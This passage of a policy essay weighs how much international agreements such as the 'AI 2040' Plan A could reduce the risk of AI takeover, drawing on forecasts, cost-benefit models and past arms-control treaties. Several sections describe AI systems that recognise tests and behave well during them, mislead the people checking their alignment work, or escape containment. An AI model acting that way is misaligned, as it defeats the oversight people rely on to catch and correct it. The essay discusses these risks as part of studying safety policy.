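If the risk is only 0.38%, institutions can lower it by at most 0.38 percentage points, so a 47-point reduction is impossible. A superforecaster who agreed with Lifland that a verified slowdown would remove 63% of the risk would estimate a reduction of about a quarter of a point.

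Part of the gap comes from how the questions were defined. The tournament counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so a world in which AI systems ruled over a few million humans would not count. The forecasts also stopped at 2100. Participants were forecasting what would happen, including how governments and companies would respond. Someone could think AI very dangerous by default and still answer 0.38%, because they expected people to notice the danger and deal with it. That person's forecast would already include a large reduction in risk from institutions, and further effort could reduce the risk by at most 0.38 percentage points.

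The 2022 forecasts predate ChatGPT, which came out a month after the tournament ended, and the systems that followed. The two sides still disagreed widely after newer evidence emerged. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the same institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The groups were small and chosen for their disagreement, so the medians don't measure how common either view is, but they do show that a gap of more than a hundredfold can persist after weeks of discussion.

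Some of that gap may come from different ideas of what intelligence can do. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence means near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Lee found the *AI 2040* scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin. thezvi thinks Lee is wrong but accepts that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because it would impose heavy burdens to prevent something they don't think is about to happen.

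### What modest efforts could buy

The estimated reductions are much smaller for government spending on preventing catastrophes than for the plans so far, which would reorganise the whole AI industry. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley suggest in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that a programme of US spending against dangers including AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war could lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade.

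There are about 330 million Americans, so 0.1% of them is 330,000 people. Governments routinely spend large sums to save far fewer. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending, even if it counts only people alive today.

Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 points are compatible with Lifland's 47 because the two estimates answer different questions. Lifland estimates what happens if the world adopts an ambitious plan, while Shulman and Thornley estimate what a budget could achieve while most of the world carries on as before. On Lifland's figures, moving a fifth of a percentage point of probability from the race to the verified slowdown would also lower the risk by about 0.1 points. A research programme or a better-prepared government agency could plausibly have an effect of that size.

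The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of the population. If the danger from AI is at least as large, a comparable sacrifice might be reasonable.

US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

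But a danger can be worth removing even if nobody knows how to remove it. Jones has to assume how quickly the risk would fall as spending rose, because no data exist from which to estimate it. If spending could remove half of a 1% risk, the benefit would be worth $50,000 a person, more than half a year's output. If it could remove only a twentieth, the benefit would be $5,000, or about 6% of a year's output. The case for spending something holds across a wide range of assumptions, but we can't use his model to estimate how much risk the money would remove, because that is one of its inputs.

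### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these numbers. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they examine the ways people can justify a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past accidents involving similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth. Neither method works for AI, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no established theory from which to calculate the risk. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason to treat it as knowledge just because it is expressed as a percentage.

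They also doubt that success at other forecasts carries over to rare events, because skill at judging those is very hard to test. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, and the true chance of each is 0.1%, the forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but there is about a 90% chance that none of the events happens. If the true chance were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance that none happened. A clean record over a hundred questions is therefore weak evidence about which estimate was better. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and economic statistics could still be off by a factor of ten, or a hundred, on extinction.

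Their other concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept, and a group of forecasters' intuition that the risk is 28% is a poor reason to close someone's laboratory.

Governments have to decide whether or not the forecasts are good. A government that lets the AI race continue is also betting that the danger is small enough to accept, and refusing to state a probability doesn't make the bet safer. People who favour continuing therefore face the same uncertainty, but that doesn't make anyone's estimates reliable.

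The ranking of plans might be reliable even if the percentages aren't. Hamamoto quotes Lifland as "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, but confident that the verified slowdown is substantially better than Plans B to D. If he has exaggerated every risk threefold, the true risk is 25% for the race and about 9% for the slowdown. The reduction shrinks from 47 percentage points to about 16, but the slowdown still removes the same share of the risk and ranks first.

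The ranking is not enough to decide policy, though, because slowing down has drawbacks. Carlsmith roughly calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misalignment by some minimum amount, which he puts between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. On Lifland's figures, the slowdown delays superintelligence by ten years and removes 47 points of risk, or 4.7 points a year, which is well above that range. If all his risks were ten times smaller, the benefit would be 0.47 points a year, which is within the range, so the delay might or might not be worthwhile. If they were a hundred times smaller, it would be about 0.05 points a year, which isn't enough. Plan A would let people use expert-level AI during the wait, so its delays would do less harm than Carlsmith's, but probably not by enough to justify the slowdown in the last case. The median superforecaster's estimate is about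 two hundred times smaller than Lifland's risk under the race, so forecasters disagree by enough to change whether the slowdown is worthwhile.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should decide whether to halt an industry by plugging 28% or 0.38% into a formula. Their objection has less force against policies that cost little and would help a lot if the danger were real, because these can be sensible over most of the range that forecasters disagree about. They themselves favour policies that don't depend on getting the probability right. The expensive, decade-long plans are justified only if the risk without them is fairly high, and they also have the largest estimated reductions.

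### Two kinds of disagreement

When two people disagree about how much institutions could reduce the risk, they may disagree about the danger itself or about how well the institutions would work. The *AI 2040* authors make a good test case, since they studied the same plans and wrote about them together. Under the race, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 10%, and Greenblatt puts it at 55%. For the verified slowdown, the individual authors all fall between 70% and 81%. In terms of risk, this gives:

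| Author | Takeover risk under the race | Under the slowdown | Reduction | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 19–30% | 60–71 points | 67–79% |
| Lifland | 75% | 28% | 47 points | 63% |
| Greenblatt | 45% | 19–30% | 15–26 points | 33–58% |

Kokotajlo thinks the agreed slowdown would remove at least twice as much risk as Greenblatt thinks it would. Their risk estimates differ by 45 points for the race but by at most 11 points for the slowdown, so almost all of this disagreement comes from how bad they think things would be without the agreement.

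Their disagreement shows in their estimates for Plan C. In *AI 2040*'s version of the plan, a leading company pauses briefly and then resumes. Kokotajlo puts the takeover risk under this version at roughly 70%, and Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. So Kokotajlo thinks that a few months of extra caution would leave most of the danger in place, and that only an international deal would remove it. Greenblatt seems to think that those few months would remove most of the danger.

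If anything, Greenblatt's figures look too favourable to Plan C, since they imply that an international deal would add almost nothing. He clearly doesn't believe that, and thezvi quotes him calling Plan A "the best plan anyone's written up". The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Plan C figure refers to one particular story and the Plan A figure covers a range of implementations, some of them bad. Still, they fit his advice in 2025 to concentrate on what companies can do.

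Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has the opposite combination of views from the superforecasters. He is even more worried about the default than the *AI 2040* authors are, but he doubts that Plan A would work as written. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Soares predicts that people working with AI systems on alignment would converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be reluctant to hear it. He thinks Plan A is valuable mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether.

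Lee and Soares would therefore both put the benefit of Plan A well below Lifland's 47 points. Better evidence about the power of advanced AI might change Lee's mind. Soares would instead need evidence that AI systems can help solve alignment without misleading the people who check their work.

Other critics accept both the danger and the technical strategy but doubt that the agreement would hold. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the threat to destroy data centres would deter cheating only while both governments remained convinced that a fast race would be unacceptably dangerous. A new president might not share that view, and public support for a pause may fade. The United States could also copy its models and methods to a safe location before anyone destroyed its data centres, so China could not rely on the destruction to erase the American lead.

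Lifland's 28% already includes some chance that the deal collapses. Someone who thinks collapse is more likely than he does should raise that estimate. If a collapse brings back the dangers of the original race, each extra ten percentage points in the probability of collapse adds about five percentage points of risk.

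## What risk would remain under capable institutions?

The most optimistic *AI 2040* author still expects about a 19% chance of AI takeover under the verified slowdown. Even a well-run slowdown could fail, because researchers might not solve alignment, some developers might evade the agreement, or the agreement might collapse.

### Failures that nobody corrects

Plan A depends on alignment research by AI systems that nobody yet trusts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the guarded data centres running these systems would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. That might keep a misaligned system from escaping, but people would still have to find any subtle flaws in the alignment methods it proposed.

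Mitchell Porter, commenting on thezvi's post, doubts that containment would work. He thinks "a million digital von Neumanns" (John von Neumann was a great twentieth-century mathematician) would escape human control however many regulations there were. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one of the planners answers a similar doubt by saying that if containment fails below expert level, governments should pause at whatever lower level it still works. Governments could do this only if they noticed that containment was failing.

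Passing many tests is weaker evidence of safety than it appears if the tests share a blind spot. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten independent tests has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous system. The system would pass all ten about one time in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance that it has learned to recognise tests and behave well during them, it would pass all ten at least 5% of the time, and adding ten similar tests would barely reduce that chance.

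People can retrain or switch off a faulty AI system as long as they are in charge. In the scenario, they give up that control around 2040, when they hand AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons. If they have misjudged those systems, they may find out too late to correct the mistake.

Monitoring can also work perfectly and still not help. Algorism, a project that proposes standards of conduct for people and AI systems, points out that in the planners' own list of possible disasters, people fail more often than instruments. In some of these scenarios, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or officials approve a weak safety case (a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to use) because they want the project to succeed. The scenarios are imagined, so they aren't evidence of how often real regulators would behave this way. Algorism wants the people who interpret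 the evidence to adopt a code of conduct, but a code seems unlikely to restrain a president who has convinced himself to scale up.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement describes a scenario in which things go wrong without anyone intending harm. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. The AI also seems slightly cleverer, though no standard benchmark shows it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were concerned about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. Before it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, a report suggests that the method may make models more inclined to scheme, and the president has to threaten other world leaders over an obscure score. The planners hope that AI assistants would make regulators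 much more competent than this. The commenter accepts that the assistants might help but doubts that they would fix the dysfunction.

### Chips that inspectors miss

Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The planners hope to trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% for a secret project. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the planners, quotes a more detailed estimate. If China began hiding chips a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is an 80% interval, so the planners don't rule out a larger share.

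The median estimate is that about 1.5 million H100-equivalents would go untracked. That is a lot of chips, but a secret project would still have far less compute than the rest of the world. The secret project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, or 400 times as many. A comment on behalf of the Plan A team, under thezvi's post, puts the chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about this and are still very uncertain.

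### Better algorithms on ordinary hardware

Hidden chips become more dangerous as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year (the rates in this example are invented). After 13 years, it would need fewer than 16 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the MIRI draft. If regulators slowed research so that the number halved every two years, this would take about 25 years. Astral Codex Ten notes that once academic-grade hardware is enough, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a verifiable deal, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

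A sudden discovery could bring that point much closer. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* puts the computing power of a human brain at about a petaFLOP per second, roughly what one H100 can do. If so, a project that found a brain-like algorithm could run more than a million human-level minds on 1.5 million hidden chips. The Plan A team replies under thezvi's post that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that finding one is hard. The team would worry more if someone could explain why Plan A would put much more effort into the search. One possible reason is that the team's own scenario has huge numbers of expert-level AI systems by the mid-2030s, which could help with the search. The plan restricts their use for AI research, but one of the planners concedes that alignment probably can't be solved without some progress in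 algorithms.

### Collapse after the chips have multiplied

The planners worry more about the deal failing than about a secret project. In a comment under thezvi's post, the team gives a roughly 50% chance that the deal dissolves or degrades significantly before 2040. If half of all attempts ended in a race as dangerous as Lifland's Plan D, those failures would contribute 37.5 percentage points of takeover risk, more than his total estimate of 28 points. If Lifland shares the team's 50% estimate, he must think many failures would be mild, or that safety work done before a collapse would still protect people afterwards.

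In a Forethought essay on "dry tinder", Tom Davidson worries about how fast events would move if Plan A collapsed late. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, it would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, when a process that would have taken a year before the growth in compute could finish within a day.

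A commenter on Forethought's essay objects that compute isn't the only input, because if an experiment takes a week, researchers must wait a week however many chips they own. This is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a year of research into about five weeks, which isn't long for governments to detect cheating, agree on what they have found and respond.

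The threat to destroy a cheater's data centres also gets harder to carry out as the economy grows. A country that kept its chip factories and robots could quickly rebuild its data centres, so the other side would have to destroy the factories and robots too. By then, they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies.

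*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, argues that the deal could become more stable over time as AI improves enforcement, particularly if lie detectors start to work well. One of the planners thinks there is about a two-thirds chance of such lie detectors in a world that pauses at expert-level AI. The most dangerous years may therefore be in the middle, when there are many more chips but no reliable lie detectors yet.

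How much the extra chips matter depends on how dangerous the original race was. As Davidson says, if a race was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't raise the risk much. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion and kept the risk at 10%, building the chips and then having the agreement collapse could be much worse than never signing it.

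### What supporters of a slowdown would restrict

Plan S is the planners' name for an indefinite halt. Soares prefers it because he doubts that alignment work under Plan A would succeed. The planners expect a halt to collapse too soon, but they don't dismiss it, and one of them told a supporter of stricter measures that it "might even be better than Plan A".

Supporters of a long halt suggest two uses for the time. One is simply to wait, since the world might become a better place to build AI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement hopes that China and America could be as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now. The other is to raise human intelligence, probably through genetic engineering, so that cleverer people can work on alignment. One of the planners doubts that this would reach most of the population within 40 years, and points out that cleverer people might also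 build superintelligence faster. Genetically engineered children would take about two decades to grow up, so this plan needs a halt of at least a generation.

A halt that stopped training but let chip factories expand would, like Plan A, build up a stock of chips that could be used for rapid training if the deal collapsed. Some supporters of a halt would therefore dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, the most advanced factories and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest details on chips, and would disperse the engineers who know how to build them. The commenter who proposes this thinks rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, during which countries could revive the deal. China's experience suggests rebuilding would be slow. According to an article quoted in the same discussion, Reuters reported that a team of former engineers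 from the Dutch manufacturer ASML completed a prototype lithography machine in China in 2025, but that it had yet to produce a working chip.

The strongest reply is that hidden chips would give a secret project a greater advantage if few other chips existed. A stock of 100,000 could then be decisive, whereas it gives a country little advantage when there are hundreds of millions elsewhere. The commenter answers that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably discover the project, and that a secret superintelligence would find fewer robots and data centres to take over. Destroying the factories would also impose a much greater sacrifice than Plan A does.

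Davidson leans towards a compromise that would hold hardware roughly constant and let software improve slowly. If this turned out badly, governments could add chips later, whereas people would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. The planners prefer to add chips because developers can then use large models whose reasoning people can read, and because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Davidson's argument from flexibility is good, but it depends on keeping the improved software secret, because a leaked algorithm would be at least as hard to take back as a data centre.

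One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would restrict AI research itself, much as the American government has long limited what experts may publish about radar and nuclear weapons. He would allow only researchers with security clearance to learn about advanced methods, and would have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. The aim would be to slow everyone down, since most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their discoveries freely.

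A respondent found a serious problem with secrecy. If the laboratories discovered how to build superintelligence on very little hardware, both governments would know the method, and either could use it in secret. Secrecy would keep the method from everyone else, but these two governments are the most able to cheat. The commenter agrees that extinction would probably still follow, but he values any delay because it gives humanity more time to get lucky. One of the planners also objects that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

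The planners consider a collapse of the agreement the most likely failure, and restricting chips is the most direct answer to it. But a government would have to be very frightened of AI to destroy its own chip industry, and a government that frightened might also keep Plan A going.

### Dangers that coordination creates

An agreement that prevented an AI takeover could still cause an existential catastrophe if it helped somebody establish a permanent dictatorship. Under Plan A, governments would have physical access to nearly all AI computing, at a time when people were using AI for business, politics and almost everything else. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* examines how little of this computing would be private. The plan would let AI companies serve consumers without storing their requests, but only on 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about one millionth of the total. Another 100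 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic form of privacy, and the remaining 100 billion would offer none.

The critique also points out that the plan has an elaborate deterrent against secret training but nothing comparable to stop a government from reading its own citizens' requests. One of the planners replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except Plan S, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it, and added that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private computing. Another commenter doubts that these good intentions would survive, because a small change to any plan that spreads power widely would give the power to whoever carries it out, and those people have an obvious reason to make that change. Democracies sometimes restrain their governments, so abuse isn't inevitable,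 but the privacy rules would be easy to drop from Plan A.

The technology writer Ramez Naam rejects the bargain, in remarks reproduced by thezvi. He accepts that the planners want to avoid authoritarianism, but he thinks their proposals would produce it and that they violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. thezvi replies that free countries already accept serious intrusions during wars and pandemics. He also argues that if nobody restrains AI, people will hand over more and more decisions to it, because those who refuse will lose to those who don't. This argument only works against someone who expects AI to become that powerful, and Naam doesn't, though he says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of rapid progress beyond human control.

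A toy calculation shows why people with different forecasts react so differently to Plan A. Suppose the plan added three percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny. Lifland's 47-point reduction in risk would shrink to a net 44 points, and he would probably still want the plan. For someone who accepts the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, the added risk of tyranny would be about eight times the extinction risk the plan was meant to prevent.

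Some ways of pausing AI concentrate power more than others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, notes in thezvi's collection of responses that a country that uses Plan A's deterrent also loses its own data centres, so it can't easily shut down people it dislikes while exempting itself. However, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines China deciding that its economy depends less on chips than America's does, and destroying everyone's data centres to get ahead. In Forethought's essay, Davidson argues that Plan A would let China nearly catch up, so China might win the race that began if the deal broke down. He expects that a Chinese win would probably produce a single global dictator, but he still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of dictatorship.

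Bad rules might also become permanent. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the plan decides too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the planners say the opposite. They have a point, because the plan raises its ceiling on AI capabilities in steps and leaves most regulatory decisions until later. But nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, and officials who have spent ten years enforcing a rule may be slow to admit it was a mistake. Algorism points to one possible mistake. The scenario pauses AI capabilities at the level of top human experts for several years, and although it includes some protections for the AI systems' welfare, its main text doesn't discuss whether the pause wrongs them.

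Individuals could use AI to lock in bad ideas without help from governments. The philosopher and computer scientist Wei Dai asks what would stop religious believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever, and others from copying them to prove their loyalty. Those assistants would be doing what their users asked. A respondent in the same discussion expects few people to choose this, but nobody has evidence either way.

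### How long should a delay last?

Other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, persist during any delay. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is a reason to wait decades rather than centuries.

Here is a toy calculation with invented numbers. The risk from AI starts at 20% and halves with every five years of delay, because researchers use the time well. Other existential risks add 0.2 percentage points a year. After t years:

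total risk in percent = 20 × (1/2)^(t/5) + 0.2t

The first year of delay removes about 2.6 percentage points of AI risk and adds only 0.2 points of other risk. Each later year removes less AI risk, until after about 19 years another year would add as much risk as it removes. Total risk is then at its minimum of about 5%, with 1.4 points from AI and 3.8 from other dangers.

The exact date doesn't matter much. Stopping after 15 years gives a total of 5.5%, and stopping after 25 gives 5.6%. The assumptions matter far more:

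| Change to the assumptions | Best delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 years | 5.2% |
| Other risks add 0.1 points a year | 24 years | 3.1% |
| Other risks add 0.5 points a year | 12 years | 9.8% |
| AI risk halves every 10 years | 28 years | 8.5% |
| AI risk halves every 50 years | 24 years | 19.1% |
| AI risk starts at 2% | 2 years | 1.9% |
| 5 of the 20 points of AI risk never go away | 17 years | 9.8% |
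| The deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, which returns AI risk to 20% | 8 years | 12.4% |

If AI risk halves only every 50 years, even the best delay lowers it by less than one percentage point, so a long pause isn't worth much unless researchers use it well. If the risk starts at 2%, waiting gains almost nothing.

The last row supports the planners' argument against an indefinite halt. A modest yearly chance that the deal will collapse cuts the best delay from 19 years to 8 and more than doubles the remaining risk. This row is pessimistic in assuming that all the safety research becomes useless once the deal ends, but it also leaves out the dry tinder, which could push the risk above 20%.

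### Does the reduction have to last?

Even a successful delay might protect only one generation. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this makes reducing existential risk much less valuable than many people think. His paper "High risk, low reward", which Riley Harris summarises, uses a simple model. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries gives:

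expected value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk r is 20% in every century and each century is worth v, the future has an expected value of 4v. Suppose institutions cut the risk by a fraction f, but only for this century. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, which counts this century and everything expected after it. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

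So halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century of value. That is still a great deal, since it includes the lives of everyone alive today, but it is not the astronomical benefit people often claim.

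The usual reply is that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall permanently. If r is the risk this century, q is the risk in each later century and v is the value of one century, then surviving this century is worth v/q, and cutting its risk by a fraction f gains frv/q. With a risk of 20% now and 0.1% per century afterwards, halving the present risk is worth 100 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 20%. If the later risk is 1%, halving the present risk is worth 10 centuries.

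Thorstad examines three reasons to expect risk to fall and finds none of them convincing. He says that people who expect humanity's wisdom to catch up with its power have never made the argument precise. Settling other planets wouldn't protect anyone from misaligned AI that could follow them there. He takes more seriously an economic model in which richer societies choose to spend more on safety, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, and new technology seems a more likely source.

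A commenter on Harris's summary complains that Thorstad leaves out the main reason many people believe in a time of perils, which is that aligned superintelligence could end it. Another replies that this hope is "severely unproven". Both are right, and although Thorstad hasn't refuted the hope, anyone who relies on it needs to explain how a single success with AI would protect people from other existential risks. In the toy calculation, those other risks total 0.2 percentage points a year, or about 18% a century. If they continued at that rate, humanity's expected future would be only about four and a half centuries long, even if AI were perfectly safe.

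To make the fall in risk permanent, institutions would have to prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence later and keep war and engineered pandemics under control. To this end, the *AI 2040* scenario gives aligned AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers, while elected and other human leaders continue to make policy. That would require alignment that lasts for thousands of years and a way for people to correct the arrangement if they had set it up badly.

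## What does the record of international cooperation suggest?

Plan A and the MIRI draft both require rival governments to sign an agreement and keep it for a decade or more. Governments have worked together to control dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. They have almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then spent nearly two decades secretly breaking it.

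### How often do treaties work?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered the best quantitative evidence in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. They then combined the estimates from the 82 better studies.

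Most of the treaties didn't achieve what their negotiators intended, and only those on trade and finance consistently worked. In the other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, a way to penalise countries that break the treaty. The review also found that successful treaties tend to work more by changing what governments regard as normal behaviour than through slow legal processes.

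Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that negotiators could get better results by including enforcement more often. That may be right, but governments probably accept penalties most readily in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to a treaty that its members want to break might lead them to leave rather than comply.

The review covers only a small share of the roughly 250,000 treaties that exist. Even if each of its 224 studies had examined a different treaty, they would cover fewer than one in a thousand. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements.

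A review like this is also poorly suited to rare agreements with very high stakes. Researchers can study a human rights treaty by comparing countries that joined early with countries that joined late or never, but for a deal between two superpowers there is no third superpower to compare them with. A small change in the chance of a disaster is hard to measure too. If a treaty cut the chance of nuclear war in a given decade from 2% to 1%, the decade would very probably pass without a nuclear war either way, so nobody could tell from the outcome that the treaty had halved the risk.

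The average treaty's poor performance is still a reasonable starting point for estimating how well an AI treaty would work. Individual cases help show when a treaty might do better or worse than average.

### Four attempts to control a dangerous technology

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Baruch Plan (1946) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
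| Who had to agree | A few producing countries, then nearly all others | The nuclear powers and the countries that might join them | Above all the United States and the Soviet Union | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| What others could verify | Production, trade and the gases in the air | Nuclear material at declared sites | Almost nothing | Mines and plants, if Moscow had admitted inspectors |
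| Substitutes | Other chemicals | An ally's protection, civilian nuclear power | Nuclear and conventional weapons | None that Moscow trusted |
| What happened | Countries phased out 98% of the chemicals | Nine countries have nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont, the largest, endorsed international limits in 1986, and it could expect to sell the replacements. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Because CFCs end up in the atmosphere, scientists could measure them there without relying on anyone to report honestly.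 In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

Nuclear non-proliferation has been a partial success. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries could rely on American or Soviet protection instead of building their own bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were visiting its declared sites, and they uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.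 The IAEA then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared sites in countries that agreed to them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. A laboratory that can grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so even an inspection might not reveal which it was doing. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was from a senior scientist who defected in 1989. The defection is a good argument for the whistleblower protections in the MIRI draft, although it came 17 years after the treaty was signed.

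The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious of the four and most closely resembles the AI proposals. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and neither side would take the first risk.

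The order of steps would matter in an AI agreement too. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept Plan A because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and it refused the Baruch Plan, under which it would have had to stop work on its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs and knew how to make more. Plan A is meant to avoid this problem by letting China catch up, which makes the deal more attractive to Beijing but harder for Washington to accept.

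Four famous cases can't establish a general rule, but the two treaties that at least partly worked both covered something measurable and offered countries an alternative to what they gave up. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty may achieve very little through signatures alone.

### How long do agreements last?

Astral Codex Ten also uses two recent failures to argue that an AI deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. One is New START, which from 2011 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It and its predecessor, START, kept some limits in place for a few decades. But the two countries stopped inspecting each other's bases in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

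The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was much shorter-lived. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions, and the main terms took effect in January 2016. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the United States anyway in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed them the following year.

Verification worked in the Iranian case, but the United States still left the deal under a new president. Plan A would run from 2029 to 2040, so it would have to survive at least two American presidential elections. An agreement as durable as New START might last long enough, although its inspections stopped after nine years. One as fragile as the Iran deal would collapse before researchers had made much use of the extra time.

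The consequences of a lapse also differ. Russia and the United States can't build thousands of warheads in a few weeks, so the end of New START left time for new negotiations. If an AI agreement collapsed after the world had built many more chips, governments might have far less time to negotiate a new one.

### How similar is AI?

Verifying AI development is more like verifying nuclear weapons than biological ones. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. But an outside observer can't tell whether a data centre is training a more dangerous model or answering ordinary customers' questions. Inspectors who only counted data centres would face the same difficulty as someone trying to tell from the outside what a Soviet vaccine factory was making. If better algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary, verifying AI development would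 become even more like verifying biological weapons.

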